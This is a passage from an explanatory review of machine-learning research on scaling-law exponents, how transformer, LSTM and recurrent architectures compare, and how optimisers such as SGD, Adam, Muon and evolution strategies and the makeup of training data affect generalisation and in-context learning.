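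Depth, the number of layers *ℓ*, limits how well the network can transform its input into a prediction. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers do similar work, each making a small correction with its own errors. Averaging *ℓ* independent errors gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/*ℓ*, just as averaging repeated measurements makes them more accurate. Liu and Gore think the evidence favours averaging over the alternative that the layers approximate one smooth process step by step, which would make the loss due to limited depth fall much faster, as 1/*ℓ*³.

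Together, these terms give a single exponent for compute. A transformer has about 12*m*²*ℓ* weights. The best shape keeps the ratio of width to depth constant, so width and depth each grow as the cube root of the number of weights, *N*, and their terms fall as *N*^(−1/3). If each training step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, *D*, so the training term falls as *D*^(−1/3). Compute, *C*, is about 6*ND*, and the best split increases *N* and *D* each as the square root of *C*. The reducible loss therefore falls as *C*^(−1/6), so a millionfold increase in compute reduces it by a factor of ten.

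Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models:

- Pythia is a public set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in four of them, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37.
- For Chinchilla, a set of scaling experiments from 2022, they used 235 of 245 reconstructed results. The free exponents were 0.34 for data, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth, where the theory predicts 0.33, 1 and 1.
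- For Farseer they used 324 of 404 results. The free exponents were 0.35 for data and 0.30 for model size, where the theory predicts 0.33 for both.

Liu and Gore left out the least-trained runs in each family, since the theory covers only well-trained models. The agreement is good, though some exponents, such as Farseer's 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size, deviate by more than the fits' stated uncertainties. They also say that Pythia covers too few sizes to test width and depth well. For Chinchilla, the curve with an exponent of one sixth closely fits their estimates of the lowest loss at each compute budget, from roughly 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations.

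The fits also suggest that a transformer's shape matters little. The best width for the Chinchilla models is about 64 times the depth, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent. With a compute exponent of one sixth, about a third more compute would offset a 5 per cent increase.

All three families are transformers, however, so they are weak evidence about other architectures. Liu and Gore predict different coefficients but the same exponents for two kinds of modified transformer: mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. This prediction assumes that the underlying mechanisms stay the same, which makes the theory harder to refute because a defender can attribute any change in the exponents to a change in mechanism.

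Other theories also predict that architecture has little effect on the exponent, but they attribute the exponent to patterns in the data, such as a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that even a two-layer transformer reading only 100 tokens at a time follows a power law. Its compute exponent was 0.212, well above Liu and Gore's one sixth (0.167). The existence of a power law therefore seems more robust than the value of its exponent.

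### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that transformers and LSTMs have different scaling exponents. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

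The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of about 1.4. The LSTM therefore needs more compute to match the transformer's performance, and the ratio of its compute to the transformer's grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Gundlach and colleagues used this result to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, all the improvements they tested together gave a gain of only 7.9 times over the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly substitute for one another. They extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times at the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance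 between model size and the amount of training text contributes 3.7, and other improvements contribute 2.6.

If the extrapolation holds, one architectural invention contributed more than all the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues counted combined. But the extrapolation reaches 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is tens of thousands of times the compute of their largest runs by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

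The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a more extensive search for good training settings could improve the LSTM's exponent. They tried two-layer LSTMs, but these performed worse than one-layer LSTMs. Their training procedure also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, while the transformer trained on sequences of 128. This may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn from distant words.

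Changes within the transformer family had much less effect. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-fashioned transformer by undoing four design changes made since 2017, including a change to how the network encodes word positions. Its exponent was 0.089, which they describe as nearly identical to the modern transformer's 0.093.

### Transformers with better exponents

Chen and colleagues claim that smaller changes to a transformer can improve its exponent. They start from a weakness of deep transformers, whose later layers have little effect on the prediction. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and as the total grows, each new addition becomes a smaller fraction of it.

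One of their remedies is a boundary operator, which they apply between large blocks of layers. If *h* is the running total and *e* is the output of the network's opening block, the operator replaces *h* with

Norm(*h*) + α*e*,

where Norm rescales *h* to a standard size and α is a fixed number. The rescaling lets later layers have their full effect again, and adding *e* reminds them of the input.

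Their other remedy is model growth. Training starts with a shallower network. Between halfway and four fifths of the way through, the program copies the trained middle block to make the network deeper, and the copies then train separately. Chen and colleagues think this helps because networks learn simple patterns first and cannot use all their depth early in training.

The researchers tuned each design separately and trained models with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. For each design, the table shows how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to match it.

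| Design | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper, with boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Deeper, with boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone brings a fixed gain, which changes only the coefficient. The gains from the boundary operator and from growth increase with compute, as they would if the exponent had changed. On a public web text dataset, the fitted exponent rose from 0.1113 for the standard transformer to 0.1168 for the design with the operator and growth.

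To test the fit, Chen and colleagues used growth to train one larger model, with 7.4 billion weights, using 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the fitted law predicted. They estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it, and they project this multiplier to rise to 2.7 at 10^25 operations, which they describe as a modern training budget. However, they did not train a standard transformer at the larger scale, so even the 1.8 depends on extrapolating its curve. The projection goes 100,000 times beyond the range of the fit and about 8,000 times beyond the larger run.

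The result also depends on careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator design with the standard transformer's settings, it still did better than the standard transformer, but its advantage no longer grew with scale. Poor tuning can also exaggerate an advantage. The designs with growth looked better against the standard transformer when the researchers kept each design's learning rate (the size of its training steps) the same for all model sizes, because this reduced the standard transformer's performance more.

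The new exponent is about 5 per cent larger than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues treated a difference of roughly the same proportion, between their modern and old-fashioned transformers, as negligible. The two groups therefore disagree partly about which differences are large enough to matter. Over a hundredfold range of compute, a 5 per cent difference in the exponent changes the multiplier by only about a quarter, and an error in tuning could easily hide or produce a change of that size.

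Even if the effect is real, it is modest. Chen and colleagues project that a developer without the boundary operator or model growth would need 2.7 times as much compute at 10^25 operations. Gundlach and colleagues project that a developer with only LSTMs would need hundreds of times as much, even at the smaller scale of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The evidence that architecture greatly affects how much compute is needed therefore comes mainly from comparing LSTMs with transformers.

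Much larger improvements in exponents may be possible outside language modelling. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a redesigned recommendation system had a training exponent 3.09 times that of its predecessor. None of the language-model studies described here found an improvement close to this size.

The best architecture can also depend on the data. In a looped transformer, the repeated layers share one set of weights. When Chen and colleagues trained on fresh text, sharing weights raised the compute needed by 6 to 16 per cent compared with giving each repetition its own weights. They then trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, enough repetition for large models to begin memorising the text. Here the best number of loops rose with the budget, from about one at the smallest to about seven at the largest. Adding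 loops matched the best loss they could get by enlarging the model, with 2.2 times less compute. They suggest that a model's tendency to memorise depends on how many weights it stores, and looping adds depth without adding weights.

### Newer recurrent and hybrid designs

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately tested an LSTM of the kind available before the transformer. More recent alternatives do much better.

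*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid of the two. The exponents in their fitted scaling laws are statistically indistinguishable, and the coefficient for model size slightly favours the hybrid. The study uses these fits to predict losses for compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^23 operations. It suggests that the range of computations an architecture can express changes its efficiency by a constant factor but does not change the exponents.

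This supports Liu and Gore's claim that architectures share exponents, but not the values they propose. The hybrid's exponents for model size and data were both about 0.22, well below one third, and imply a compute exponent of about 0.11. The confidence intervals for the architectures were also wide and overlapped broadly, so the study may not rule out differences as small as the 5 per cent that Chen and colleagues report.

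Exponents are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the text, on how researchers divide it into tokens and on their estimate of the irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 for the transformer is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found when dividing text the same way. The original Chinchilla study, which used different text and a different method, found 0.154. This gap between studies of transformers is larger than the gap between the LSTM and the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so comparisons within a single study are much more informative.

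*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, outperforms the transformer. At a given compute budget, the best xLSTM has more weights than the best transformer and trains on a similar amount of text. The extra weights fit within the budget because the xLSTM's recurrent operation uses less compute than attention. In a plot of loss against model size, the best models of both designs at each budget fall close to the same line.

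The xLSTM's success suggests that recurrent networks can scale well, and that the old LSTM scaled badly because of its particular design. This gives some support to Gwern's guess that recurrent networks could have replaced the transformer. But the xLSTM was itself an invention, made several years after the transformer. Its success shows that a good substitute exists, but gives little evidence about how easily researchers would have found one if nobody had invented the transformer.

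These comparisons are also small compared with modern training runs. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, describes scaling experiments with up to 3 billion weights and compute budgets of 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 operations. A run of 10^25 operations uses 25,000 times as much compute as the largest of these. At that scale, a small difference in scaling exponents could have a considerably larger effect.

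### Similar losses, different abilities

Two architectures with similar losses may still differ in what they can do, as in Gwern's example of a model that guesses pronouns at random. Copying is another example. Suppose a model must repeat 1,000 random digits from a text. A memory needs about 3,300 bits to distinguish all 10^1000 possible strings, so a recurrent network with a smaller memory will fail on most of them, however long it trains. A transformer can look back at each digit when it needs it. Ordinary text rarely contains long random strings, so the recurrent network's failure would hardly affect its average loss.

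Recurrent networks can have an advantage over transformers in tasks that require tracking a changing state. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists hundreds of swaps between cups. A recurrent network can store the ball's position and update it after each swap. A transformer processes the whole list in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If there are more swaps than layers, it cannot apply one swap per layer, so it must either learn to combine many swaps at once or output intermediate positions as it goes.

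Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that loss is an unreliable guide to such abilities. Mamba, for example, often has a lower loss than a transformer early in training because it memorises quickly, yet it does poorly on complex reasoning. To measure abilities separately, Allen-Zhu trained models on artificial tasks. He left out copying because even small models can learn it easily. In one task, the model receives a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and must name the item a certain number of links after a given one, without writing down the steps in between.

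Transformers could follow two to four times as many links as linear models such as linear attention and Mamba, but the linear models could store about 40 per cent more facts in their weights. The linear models' memories were easily large enough for the task, so the limit in the copying example does not explain why they followed fewer links. Allen-Zhu attributes this to small errors in storing and retrieving information, which accumulate with each link.

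Allen-Zhu removed part of the difference by adding a small component he calls a Canon layer, which mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens just before it. With Canon layers, a simple form of linear attention went from following one link to following four, and overtook a version of Mamba. Transformers also improved, and still led by two to four times when every design had Canon layers. Mamba already contains a similar component, and when he removed it, Mamba's performance fell to the level of simple linear attention. Most of Mamba's advantage therefore came from one small part that other architectures could easily adopt.

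Differences between architectures may matter less in real text than in artificial tasks, so Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Linear models were again worse than transformers at retrieving information from the input. Every architecture failed even the simplest reasoning test, which required combining two facts, so the experiment could not show which would reason better at a larger scale. Many of the other differences were too small to interpret, because changing only the random seed or the order of the data could shift a model's score by 2 to 4 percentage points.

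## Changing the optimiser

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples with a vast number of different weight settings. Only some of these settings generalise, meaning that they also give right answers on new examples. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced settings that do not generalise by successfully training small networks to get 11 training examples right and five test examples wrong.

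Ordinary training usually ends in parameter settings that generalise to new data. Gradient descent may favour these settings, or they may be so common that almost any search would end in one. If they are that common, engineers could replace gradient descent with any practical procedure that lowers the loss, and a model's abilities would depend little on the optimiser. If training finds them because gradient descent favours them, the optimiser is one of the conditions that advanced AI depends on.

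### From weights to functions

Different settings of the weights can make a network compute the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. Take a network with a single unit and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0

and 0 otherwise. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. Twelve settings give the function that always outputs 0, and four give the function that always outputs 1. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and the last three have none. The two simplest functions therefore take up 16 of the 27 settings. This is a simplicity bias, and it exists before any training.

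Now suppose there are three training examples, covering every pair of inputs except two 1s, and the right output for each is 0. Two functions fit. One always outputs 0, and the other, AND, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If functions are weighted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, the two are equally likely. But 13 settings fit the examples, and 12 of them always output 0.

Guess-and-check is a training procedure that relies on this bias alone. It draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits every training example, and repeats until it finds a network that does. In the example, it would choose the constant function with probability 12/13. That is a good choice if the right function is simple, but if the right function is AND, the procedure gets the remaining input wrong 12 times out of 13.

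The volume hypothesis holds that, for real networks and real data, the weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit it but generalise badly. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) regard this as a consequence of simplicity bias, because whether a setting generalises depends on the task as well as on the network. They cite evidence that the probability of random weights producing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity.

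Even if the hypothesis is true, guess-and-check may be too slow to be practical. Let *p* be the probability that a random guess gives the correct function. The procedure then needs at most 1/*p* guesses on average, since the correct function always fits the examples. A function that errs on 5 per cent of inputs passes *n* random examples with probability 0.95^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, 370 examples are enough to keep the chance of accepting a function that bad, or worse, below 1 per cent. If *p* is 10^(−100), about 4,600 examples are enough, but the search could take 10^100 guesses. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, far more slowly than the limit on the number of guesses.

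### Guessing against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis on a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights. They trained it to tell two classes of image apart using between 2 and 32 examples. Guess-and-check would have needed too many attempts with a larger training set, since answers chosen by coin toss would match even 32 labels only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. It reached a test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. So did pattern search, which improves the weights by trial and error. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the network and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

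Larger networks had already provided some evidence for this. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an experiment in which 11 gradient methods and two others trained the same network, VGG13. The resulting networks differed in performance, but all generalised far better than a linear model, which shows that many optimisers are good enough.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the LeNet comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights from the range −1 to 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies its examples correctly, the loss is tiny, so the gradient almost vanishes and SGD stops improving while the examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess-and-check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this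 network by the same positive number doesn't change which class it predicts.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 examples to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent and guess-and-check's did not change. When SGD started from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, it almost always improved their test accuracy. So with this little data, SGD reaches a small subset of the weights that fit the training data, and that subset does unusually well on test images.

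Widening the networks improved SGD's results but not guess-and-check's, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding depth made guess-and-check's results worse, while SGD's either got worse or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

The pattern is different in matrix factorisation, a simplified theoretical setting in which the network is essentially a product of matrices. There, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. The answer to whether networks need gradient descent will therefore depend on which networks and tasks are considered.

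How much the optimiser matters also depends on the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments against the volume hypothesis had used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a technique borrowed from molecular simulation. They found that typical weight settings with a low training loss often generalised as well as those found by SGD, or better. In one case, this advantage disappeared when the network became wide enough.

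Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. They used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. Guess-and-check would never finish with so many examples, so they estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program moved between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It updated its estimates as it went and favoured moves towards the rarer combinations, which let it reach settings that guess-and-check would practically never find. A single estimate took up to 645 hours.

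The table shows results for the simplest of their three networks, which had about 76,000 weights. The "typical fit" is the most common test accuracy, in per cent, among all the settings that fit the training images perfectly. The next column is for gradient training that uses all the images at every step. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical fit | All images per step | SGD |
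|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

For every network and dataset, the advantage of gradient training was smaller with 600 images than with 30, though in four of the 12 comparisons it grew between 300 and 600 images. It never disappeared, and with 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points.

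Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data grow. Their figures support this less clearly when compared as error rates instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the typical network that fit the training data made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained on all images at each step with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These training sets are all tiny, so extrapolating to modern models would be a guess.

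The results count against the explanation that gradient training generalises because its batches are random. Training on all images at every step matched or beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

### What random networks can guarantee

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random networks can generalise even when the examples are numerous and the weights vary continuously. They consider a learner that chooses uniformly among all the settings of a large network that fit *n* training examples. The large network has width *W* and depth *D*, and every weight lies between −*M* and *M*. The key assumption is that a smaller network, with width *w* and depth *d* and weights in the same range, could already produce the right outputs to within a small tolerance. With high probability, the chance that the random network is wrong on a new input is then at most of the order of

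*wdWD*/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof counts copies of the small network inside the large one. Some of the large network's units can reproduce the small network, while strongly negative biases keep the other units at zero. The outgoing weights of those other units then multiply zero, so they can take any value in the range without changing the output. One solution for the small network therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of solutions for the large one. With enough examples, this volume is far larger than the volume of settings that fit by luck and generalise badly.

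Suppose a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10. Then *wdWD* is 300,000, so three million examples would bring the bound to about 10 per cent if the constants and logarithms were 1. The large network has roughly ten million weights, so the guarantee can begin to apply with fewer examples than weights.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If somebody corrupts *m* of the labels, the bound becomes *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*, which still goes to zero if *m* becomes a negligible fraction of the examples. If a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is of the order of *W*ε. For a network of width 1,000, that guarantee is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

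Good solutions can still be hard to find, because the theorem concerns a network drawn from those that already fit. Madhow and Wang state that nobody could feasibly run a learner that works this way. Their construction requires about *wWD* weights to fall within narrow intervals, or 100,000 weights in the example. If each interval covered a tenth of the allowed range, a random guess would satisfy all of them with probability 10^(−100,000). Other settings may also fit, so the true chance of success could be higher, but the proof establishes only this lower bound.

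The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a small network can do the task. This is a version of the claim that the world is simple in a way that suits the architecture, and for a task such as predicting text, nobody knows how small the network could be. If the assumption holds, an optimiser may not need a special bias towards solutions that generalise, but it still has to find a solution.

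### Searching without gradients

Engineers compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and requires each operation to have a usable slope. Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation and, like natural selection, rely only on how well each variant performs. They make random changes to the weights, score the results and move towards the changes that scored well.

In the doubling model from the first section, the loss is 10 at *w* = 0, 9.025 at *w* = 0.1 and 11.025 at *w* = −0.1. From *w* = −0.1 to *w* = 0.1, the loss falls by 2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope at *w* = 0 is −10. This equals the gradient, so the next step is the same as in gradient descent.

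For a model with many weights, θ stands for the whole list of weights. The program draws *N* random directions, *v*₁ to *v*_*N*, each with one random number per weight. It evaluates the score *f*, for instance the loss with its sign reversed, after moving a small distance σ in each direction. It then updates the weights by

θ ← θ + (α/(*N*σ)) × the sum of *f*(θ + σ*v*_*i*) *v*_*i* over all *N* directions,

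where α is the step size. Directions with higher scores count for more in the sum. *N* is the size of the population.

Each trial yields only one number, whereas backpropagation yields a slope for every weight. In a model with *d* weights, a random direction captures on average only 1/*d* of the squared length of the gradient, so a million random directions in a model with a billion weights capture about a thousandth.

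*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that makes large populations possible with much less computation. Randomly changing a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights normally takes a million random numbers, but EGGROLL can build the change by multiplying two lists of 1,000 numbers. Each trial then explores only a restricted kind of change, but the sum of many trials can change the table in any way. This made training billion-weight models with large populations about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

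EGGROLL trained a small language model from random weights. The model was a six-layer recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time and used only 8-bit integers, which make gradient training awkward. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation and SGD. Both used 16 sequences of text per step.

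The comparison gives evolution strategies an advantage because the transformer was trained with plain SGD. Engineers rarely do this, because the optimiser Adam usually works much better on transformers. The two models also had different architectures and number formats, so the result does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. Both losses are high, given that large language models commonly get below one bit per byte on English text. According to Gwern, a model at 3.40 bits would still be learning letter patterns and common words, not reasoning.

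The run with the largest population took about 180 times as many hours of processor time as the transformer. A population of two performed far worse than the large populations on the same amount of data. Language-model pretraining without gradients is therefore possible on a small scale, but the experiment provides no evidence that the amount of computation would be practical on a large one.

Evolution strategies do better at fine-tuning, where the model already has most of the abilities it needs. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above average more likely. With the same hardware and training time, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. EGGROLL also did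 better with a model of 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems.

EGGROLL also trained a model with 14 billion weights, which GRPO needed too much memory to train. Twelve hours of training on 32 processors raised the model's accuracy from 13 to 30 per cent on one set of competition problems, from 7 to 33 on another, and from 11 to 13 on a third, harder set.

Part of EGGROLL's advantage over GRPO comes from the choice of model. In the puzzle experiment, the recurrent network's fixed-size memory let EGGROLL test 1,024 answers at once on each processor, while GRPO could test only 64. On transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

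Other researchers have fine-tuned language models with only about a hundred random directions per update, which is surprisingly few for models with billions of weights. This probably works because pretraining leaves a model at a point where many small changes to its weights can improve the score, so a search does not have to find one particular direction. If so, these results are better evidence about the base model than about how far evolution strategies could get from random weights.

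Sarkar and colleagues' theory also limits how independent this evidence is. They prove that if the score is reasonably smooth near the current weights, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the gradient as the number of weights, *d*, grows, provided that the size of the random changes, σ, shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. In that regime, evolution strategies use more computation to do roughly what gradient descent does. Their success shows that backpropagation is not essential, but not that a very different kind of search would find the same solutions. With larger random changes, the update depends on more than the local slope, and for some scoring functions it grows without limit.

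### SGD, Adam and Muon

Optimisers that use gradients differ in how they turn those gradients into weight updates. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size. Muon treats a whole table of weights together, rescaling the update so that all the independent directions of change in the table have the same strength.

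SGD and Adam can produce different functions even when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, both weights start at 0, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. The gradient for *w*₂ is always twice the gradient for *w*₁, so SGD moves *w*₂ twice as far and ends at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2. Adam cancels the factor of two, moves both weights equally and ends with both at 5/3. Both models output 5 on the training example, but on a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the SGD model outputs 1 and the Adam model about 1.67. Neither is better in general, since the training example doesn't determine the right answer for the new input.

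Muon can also change the order in which a network learns. Suppose a network with two layers and no nonlinear operations has to learn two independent patterns, one of strength 10 and one of strength 1. It starts with a strength of 0.001 for each. Because the layers multiply, very small gradient steps make the learned strength *a* of a pattern grow at the rate

2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where *s* is the pattern's true strength. The strong pattern is half learned after 0.46 units of time and the weak one only after 3.45. For most of the time in between, the network has learned one pattern and almost none of the other, so it computes a simpler function than the one that generated the data.

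An idealised version of Muon removes this preference. In each layer it adds the same amount to both patterns at every step, so their learned strengths stay equal until the weak pattern is fully learned, when the strong pattern has reached only a tenth of its true strength. Learning both patterns at the same rate would help if the weak pattern were a rare but useful fact, but would do harm if it were noise or an accident of the training set. The calculation leaves out nonlinear operations and random batches, so it shows how an optimiser could lose a simplicity bias, but not how much that matters in a large language model.

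Evidence from trained networks also suggests that different optimisers reach different kinds of solution. The loss barriers between solutions found by SGD tend to be lower than those between solutions found by a quasi-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This holds even when researchers stop both methods early enough to get adequate test results.

Peleg and Hein raise the further possibility that today's networks could be smaller if they were trained with a better optimiser. Their narrowest LeNet generalised well when trained on 400 examples, so weights that solve the task exist even in a network that small. With only a few examples, SGD did not find such weights, although it came closer in wider networks. They ask whether an optimiser with a different bias could do as well in the narrow network as SGD does in wider ones. If so, the need for large networks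 would be partly due to how engineers train them.

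## Changing the training data

The same architecture and optimiser can produce different abilities from different data. For example, experiments after GPT-3 showed that training produces in-context learning, a general ability that nobody designed into that model, only with some kinds of data.

### Two ways to reach the right answer

Suppose a story introduces Dr Osei as a vet, and a later sentence begins "Dr Osei works as a". A model can complete the sentence by using the word "vet" from earlier in the story, which is in-context learning. If Dr Osei also appears in thousands of stories in the training data, the model may have stored her job in its weights, which is in-weights learning. Only in-context learning works for characters who don't appear in the training data.

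When a model can succeed in training either by memorising or by using the context, the two strategies compete. With softmax, the size of the gradient on the right answer's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer, so it falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50 per cent to 0.01 at 99 per cent. Once one strategy has made the model this confident, the training signal for the other is about fifty times weaker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a race, in which a model learns to use the context if that becomes useful before it memorises the training tasks.

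In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which data favour each strategy. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A 12-layer transformer received eight drawings with their labels and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label from there. In the other sequences, the eight drawings were chosen at random. Ordinary text is bursty too, since a rare name often appears several times on one page and then not again for a long time.

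To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters from outside the training set and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from the training set that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. When 90 per cent of sequences were bursty, it also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. More characters make each one rarer and so harder to memorise, while copying from the context works equally well for all of them. Allowing several labels per character, or more variation between drawings of the same character, had a similar effect. In most of these experiments, in-weights learning worsened as in-context learning improved.

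Large language models can do both, and the uneven frequency of words may help explain why. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item ranked *x* is proportional to

1/*x*^α,

where α sets how uneven the distribution is. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up 0.08 per cent of the data if α is 0, about 29 per cent if α is 1 and about 94 per cent if α is 2. When Chan and colleagues set α to 1, the model memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Natural languages also have an α of about 1, though the researchers warn that the best value may differ in other training setups.

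### How many tasks are enough

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many different tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can learn new ones from context. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. Each input, *x*, was also a list of eight numbers, and its answer was the sum of the products of matching entries in *w* and *x*, plus noise. The model was given up to 16 inputs with their answers and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers drew all the training tasks from a fixed set, whose size they varied.

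A version with one number instead of eight shows the two strategies available to the model. Suppose the training set contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new task is "multiply by 5". A learner that assumes every task comes from the training set will settle on 3, however many examples it sees. Ridge regression, a standard method that makes no such assumption, estimates the multiplier as

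(sum of *xy*)/(sum of *x*² + σ²),

where *y* is the answer and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the experiment. If every example has input 1 and answer 5, the estimate is 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and 50/10.25, or about 4.9, after ten.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner restricted to the training set. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Further training on the same tasks brought the model closer to the restricted learner below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the model therefore became better at new tasks without training on any additional ones.

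Above the threshold, the transformer's training loss was slightly higher than the restricted learner's would have been, which is the lowest possible. The model could solve new tasks only because it had missed that optimum. This is an inductive bias of the whole training setup, and the threshold varies with that setup. The threshold was only about 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer. More layers or greater width raised it, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. A larger model may therefore need more varied data before it generalises.

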